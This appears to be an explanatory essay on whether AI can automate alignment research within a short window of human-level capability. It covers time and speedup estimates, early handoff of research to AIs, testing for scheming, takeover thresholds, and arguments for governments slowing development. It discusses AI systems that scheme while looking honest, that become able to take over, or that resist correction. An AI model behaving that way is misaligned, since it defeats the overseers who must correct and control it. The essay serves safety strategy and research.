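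Preparation may also be more valuable when the period is short, but only up to a point. If the research takes eight months and the period lasts six, saving two months of setup could allow the research to finish in time. The same saving would achieve almost nothing in a two-week period, because the research would still take six months.

### Using AI to make the period longer

The calculation treats the length of the period as fixed, but people could use AI to extend it. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI does research that makes AI more capable. In the other, developers use safe AI to work on safety, and the results let them safely use more capable AI, which does more safety work. The second loop has to keep ahead of the first or slow it down.

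Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI is very useful for safety but can't disempower humanity. The top of that range depends partly on how well the rest of the world has prepared. AI could raise the capability an AI would need to take over by finding and repairing security flaws in important software, watching for AI systems acting without permission, and helping develop vaccines against engineered diseases. It could also help design ways to verify agreements between countries, which would make a slowdown easier to negotiate.

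A rough model shows how much this might add. If the period would last six months, and each month of AI labour extends it by a fraction x of a month, then:

total length in months = 6 ÷ (1 − x)

If x is 0.2, the period lasts seven and a half months, and if x is 0.5, it lasts a year. In practice x would probably fall over time, because people would make the easiest improvements first while AI capabilities advanced faster. Many defences also take a long time to put in place. AI might design a good monitoring scheme in a week, but governments would still have to agree to it and install the equipment.

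Some of this work could start before the human-level period begins. Carlsmith suggests that AI may be able to help countries coordinate before it is good enough to do alignment research. In that case, a company that waited for an automated alignment researcher would miss some of its best opportunities to gain time.

Carlsmith isn't sure that the useful range exists, or that AI would stay in it long enough to matter. People might also fail to get AI to use abilities it already has. Past that range, AI enters what he calls the "spicy zone", where it could take over and people rely on it choosing not to. AI could still do safety work there, but only if people had already made enough progress on alignment.

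### When AI learns skills in an unhelpful order

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the plan could also fail because of "unlucky orderings" of capabilities. AI might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, even safety research that closely resembles AI research. In the extreme case, it might be good only at making later models learn from less data. A company could then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming and have no AI that could help it prepare.

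Wiblin objected that an AI with such narrow skills couldn't take over. Cotra replied that it might still discover, almost by blind search, a training method that quickly produced a much more general AI. The dangerous system would then arrive after hardly any period of human-level AI.

Cotra does expect AI to be useful for a good deal of technical safety research, because much of it looks like ordinary machine-learning research. At the time of the 2025 interview, her friends who got large speedups from AI were safety researchers, while AI was much worse at her own work of thinking through unusual arguments and deciding on grants. She also points out that a company with AI that is very good at AI research can direct it to train the skills it lacks.

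AI might also learn to cause a particular harm before it learns to prevent it. Wiblin's example was a model that can design dangerous viruses arriving before any model that can work out the countermeasures. For such cases, Cotra recommends that people specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at when time is short, such as stockpiling protective equipment. For alignment, the equivalent would be AI becoming able to take over before it can do all the research needed to prevent a takeover. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt and Stastny consider this unlikely but possible.

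Judgement on conceptual questions is the skill that matters most and the one most likely to arrive late. An AI trusted with alignment has to decide which safety problems deserve attention, what the evidence implies about a more capable successor, and when building that successor is worth the risk. Nobody can quickly tell whether it decided well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve coding and to remove faults that annoy customers, but Greenblatt and Stastny see little commercial pressure to improve judgement where feedback is slow or absent. Reliably preventing scheming also brings no short-term profit, because a scheming AI can look as good as an honest one.

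Companies could train this judgement deliberately. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest practice in forecasting, or in games where players have to act without knowing how the game's world works, because both need good judgement but are easy to score. Companies could also pay experts for examples of good conceptual work. As a test, an AI could try to reproduce unpublished findings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, since it couldn't have seen them in training.

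In a hypothetical timetable without such training, AI does good alignment experiments from month 0, judges conceptual questions well from month 9, and becomes too capable to correct in month 12. Researchers get twelve months of help with experiments, but only three months of help with both experiments and conceptual questions. If training brings good judgement forward to month 6, they get six months of help with both. But if the same training also makes AI more capable in general, so that people lose the ability to correct it in month 9, researchers still get only three months of help with both, and three fewer months of help with experiments.

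Better judgement might also make scheming more likely, because an AI that reasons well about difficult questions may notice that its aims differ from its developers' and plan accordingly. But a company could get the judgement it needs from a weaker model, which would probably be less able to scheme. This helps only if the training leads the company to stop at a lower capability. If the company kept scaling up, it would have a more capable model that also had better judgement.

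It might be impossible to get the required judgement from a weak model. People make sound decisions in unfamiliar areas partly because they can learn from very few examples. An AI that learned as efficiently as a top expert could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, so it might soon become superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI can manage without learning this efficiently by relying on its other strengths, but they aren't confident.

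### The argument for an early handoff

Even an AI with good judgement could have too little time if people checked everything it did. A commentator on Greenblatt's work has illustrated this with a responsible company that is three months ahead of a reckless competitor. To deal with the danger in time, the company needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the human pace:

25 years ÷ 3 months = 100

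125 years ÷ 3 months = 500

Research would have to go 100 to 500 times as fast as with people alone. The commentator guesses that careful human checking, even with AI assistance, would limit the speedup to about ten times, so three months would produce only two and a half years of progress. The company would therefore have to let AI work without waiting for people to understand each result. It should use the weakest AI that can do the job, because more capable AI is more likely to scheme and stopping capability development sooner leaves more of the company's lead for the research.

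The commentator estimates that AI researchers would think 50 times as fast as people and get three times as much done by working around the clock. Having 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 people would add another factor of 10 to 20. Multiplying these factors gives a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000, well above the 500 required.

With slower AI, most of that margin disappears. If each second of human thought takes 100 tokens, and an AI researcher splits them among ten parallel streams that each run at 35 tokens per second, it is only about 10.5 times as fast as a person, including the longer working day. The larger workforce raises this multiple to between 105 and 210, barely enough for the easiest case.

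Waiting for training runs and experiments is an even bigger problem for the argument. Twenty-five years is 300 months, so if 1% of the work is waiting, that takes up the whole three months. An early handoff removes the delay from human review but not this waiting, so it could help only if nearly all the work is thinking or very quick experiments, or if the AI finds a way to gain more time.

The amount of progress needed is also a guess. If five years of progress were enough, research would have to go only 20 times as fast, and people could still check a good part of it. If governments secured a two-year pause, making the original 25 to 125 years of progress in that time would require a speedup of about 13 to 63 times. The case for an early handoff is therefore strongest when the problem is hard and the lead is short, which is also when a mistaken handoff is most likely.

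### What a safe handoff would require

Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind AIs that would do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, deal with outside threats such as reckless competitors, and make the strategic decisions. The AIs must not scheme, and they must pursue what people want even on huge projects that nobody can check. They also need sound judgement, and they must keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work while letting people correct them or shut them down.

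The AIs wouldn't have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, and small early faults shrink over time. They think AIs about as capable and wise as the best human safety experts would probably be good enough. They are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but don't know how hard it would be to reach.

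Staying in the basin takes work, which slows a company relative to competitors that skip it. If every month of capability research requires half a month of extra work on alignment and judgement, a three-month lead is enough for six months of capability progress. If the extra work takes ten times as long as the capability research, the same lead is enough for about nine days' progress. Greenblatt and Stastny expect the burden to shrink eventually, because alignment work should benefit more than capability research from plentiful AI labour.

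They guess that, with a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month of lead. The AIs could use that month to gain more time, for instance by helping to negotiate with competitors or giving competitors better alignment methods. But the estimate assumes the hardest part has already gone well. If a hurried company had, for example, a 40% chance of making a good start, its overall chance of success by this route would be about 36%.

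A good start depends heavily on testing. People would have to test the AIs on work that humans can check and use the results to estimate how the AIs would behave on work that humans can't. One method is to train several models with different amounts of human supervision and see how quickly their behaviour gets worse as the supervision weakens. Another is to give the AIs a long trial project. If the AIs would have five months to work after the handoff, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover the equivalent of about four years of human work. People might then need many months to judge the result.

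Greenblatt and Stastny expect this testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it in a few months, and much easier if it has a few years. This is a problem for the early-handoff argument, because if testing used two months of a three-month lead, the AIs would have one month left and the required speedup would rise to between 300 and 1,500 times. A company could skip most of the testing, but then it would have little reason to believe that the AIs weren't scheming.

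A failed early handoff would also rule out other ways of avoiding disaster. If the company had waited another six months, its competitor might have run into trouble or governments might have intervened. More capable models also may not always be more likely to scheme, because if they learn from fewer examples, people could check each one more carefully.

Greenblatt and Stastny would much prefer more time, and recommend a hurried handoff only if there is no better option. A company would have to compare what another month of human testing would achieve with what the AIs could do in the same time. Greenblatt and Stastny would use most of the company's lead before the handoff, since the AIs should be able to work very quickly afterwards. They also worry that companies will find it easier to train a more capable model than to admit they are handing over control, and will put off preparing for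 the handoff while capabilities keep rising. Once in charge of the work, the AIs might advise the company to slow down, and its leaders might refuse.

### Whether people can delegate research they can't do

John Wentworth thinks people will struggle to get good alignment research from AI mainly because they don't understand the subject well enough. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some drawn in green ink. A client this confused can't ask for the right thing, choose a competent expert, or tell whether the work is good.

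In Wentworth's AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with a plan's outcome, and the output is yes. Colleagues examine the model's internal workings, see that it is only predicting what text would normally follow the question, and find no sign of deception. Their manager decides that the answer must be trustworthy, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Better lie detection wouldn't help, because the answer isn't a lie. Trial and error wouldn't help either, because nobody knows that anything has gone wrong.

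*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a related worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people reward research they can't judge, AI may learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively. Its example is the 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over takeoff speeds, which left many people unsure who was right. AI could produce thousands of reasonable arguments like that without settling the question.

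A reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that understanding an idea is usually easier than inventing it. Otherwise, anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince others, and good ideas would rarely be accepted in any field. This is a good reply to the claim that delegation can't work at all, but it is less reassuring about a rushed company. The reviewer had in mind people who move one step at a time and think hard about each proposal, whereas a reckless company might simply ask its AI for a plan and follow it.

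Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that disagreement among experts is such a serious obstacle. They think AIs with judgement as good as that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably do well enough, although these four disagree a great deal. Worse judgement might make the work five times slower. That could be tolerable over ten years, but in the three-month example it would reduce a 500-fold speedup to 100-fold.

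Wentworth also advises people who hope to delegate alignment to prepare by learning as much as they can about aligning AI much smarter than themselves, especially the hardest parts. He doesn't expect anyone to master the subject in time, but thinks even partial understanding would help them ask better questions and notice more failures. In the calculation above, this understanding would raise both L and S. It would still be useful if governments paused AI development and people had to do more of the research themselves.

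### Slowing down before the period begins

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants governments to slow AI down immediately. He told Reed in a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though it might take 10 to 20. Irving thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

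Irving's main worry is a "phase shift" when AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it. All the evidence so far comes from models below that point. At DeepMind, he worked on a model called Sparrow that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. If alignment similarly fails to carry over beyond the human level, a longer human-level period may not help much, because researchers would still be studying AI from before the shift.

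For this reason Irving wants a broader range of research as well as more time. Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, uses mathematical models and small experiments to reproduce problems that should appear only in AI above human level. He thinks AI could automate much of this theoretical work, because it can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. A proof that a popular alignment method must fail under certain conditions would also be useful, because it could persuade companies to abandon the method or give governments a reason to slow down.

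Irving describes several things governments could do. Any country can work on its own defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Governments could arrange a pause of a few months just before companies train a very dangerous model, and shift resources to safety. The extra time might let companies use safer methods that run two to ten times slower. The most ambitious step would be a treaty for a longer slowdown. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten company and national leaders might be enough, but admits it would be hard to get.

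He and Carlsmith differ over when to use a limited amount of restraint, which Carlsmith would rather save for the sweet spot. But Carlsmith accepts that slowing down early could make it easier to slow down again, since governments would have built the institutions and gained practice. If an early three-month pause made a later six-month pause possible, the early one would be well worth it.

Greenblatt and Stastny think the best plan depends on how much time people can get. With only a few months, they would use most of the time at the highest level of AI capability they could make reasonably safe. With ten years, they would slow down throughout, but keep some time for the last stage before the handoff and some for the AIs to use after it. With decades, they might pause immediately and work on alternatives such as whole brain emulation.

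An early slowdown and preparation are therefore compatible, though they draw on the same pool of people. Irving thinks many, but not all, safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits, because the companies already employ so many that one more adds little. The hundredth person preparing for automated alignment may lower the risk less than the tenth person advising a government, even if preparation does more good overall.

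### Research that AI could finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that alignment research that would take people decades is still worth doing, even if within a few years AI will be too capable to correct. AI could finish the research during the human-level period, and would do so better if people had already defined the problem and made some progress. Even a very incomplete theory would give researchers something specific to ask AI for. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study, and it may lack conceptual judgement.

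Replying to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI would work on the theory only if a company's leaders, or the AIs they listen to, chose it over other uses of their computing power. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should make their work credible and easy to follow, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Wentworth answered that outside researchers could use publicly available models without asking a company's leaders. That works as long as companies keep selling access to their best models. If they kept those models for their own research, outsiders would have to use weaker ones.

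Another commenter thought short timelines would make this kind of research about ten times less useful. Work on a distant theory takes time away from existing models and government policy, and a mistaken theory could send AI in the wrong direction. The factor of ten is a guess, but the objection is sound. If the factor is right, a theory that would lower the risk by 5 points if people had decades to complete it would lower it by half a point under short timelines. A researcher who could lower the risk by a whole point elsewhere would do more good there. But the theory would still be a good choice for a mathematician whose best alternative is to join a crowded project and lower the risk by a tenth of a point.
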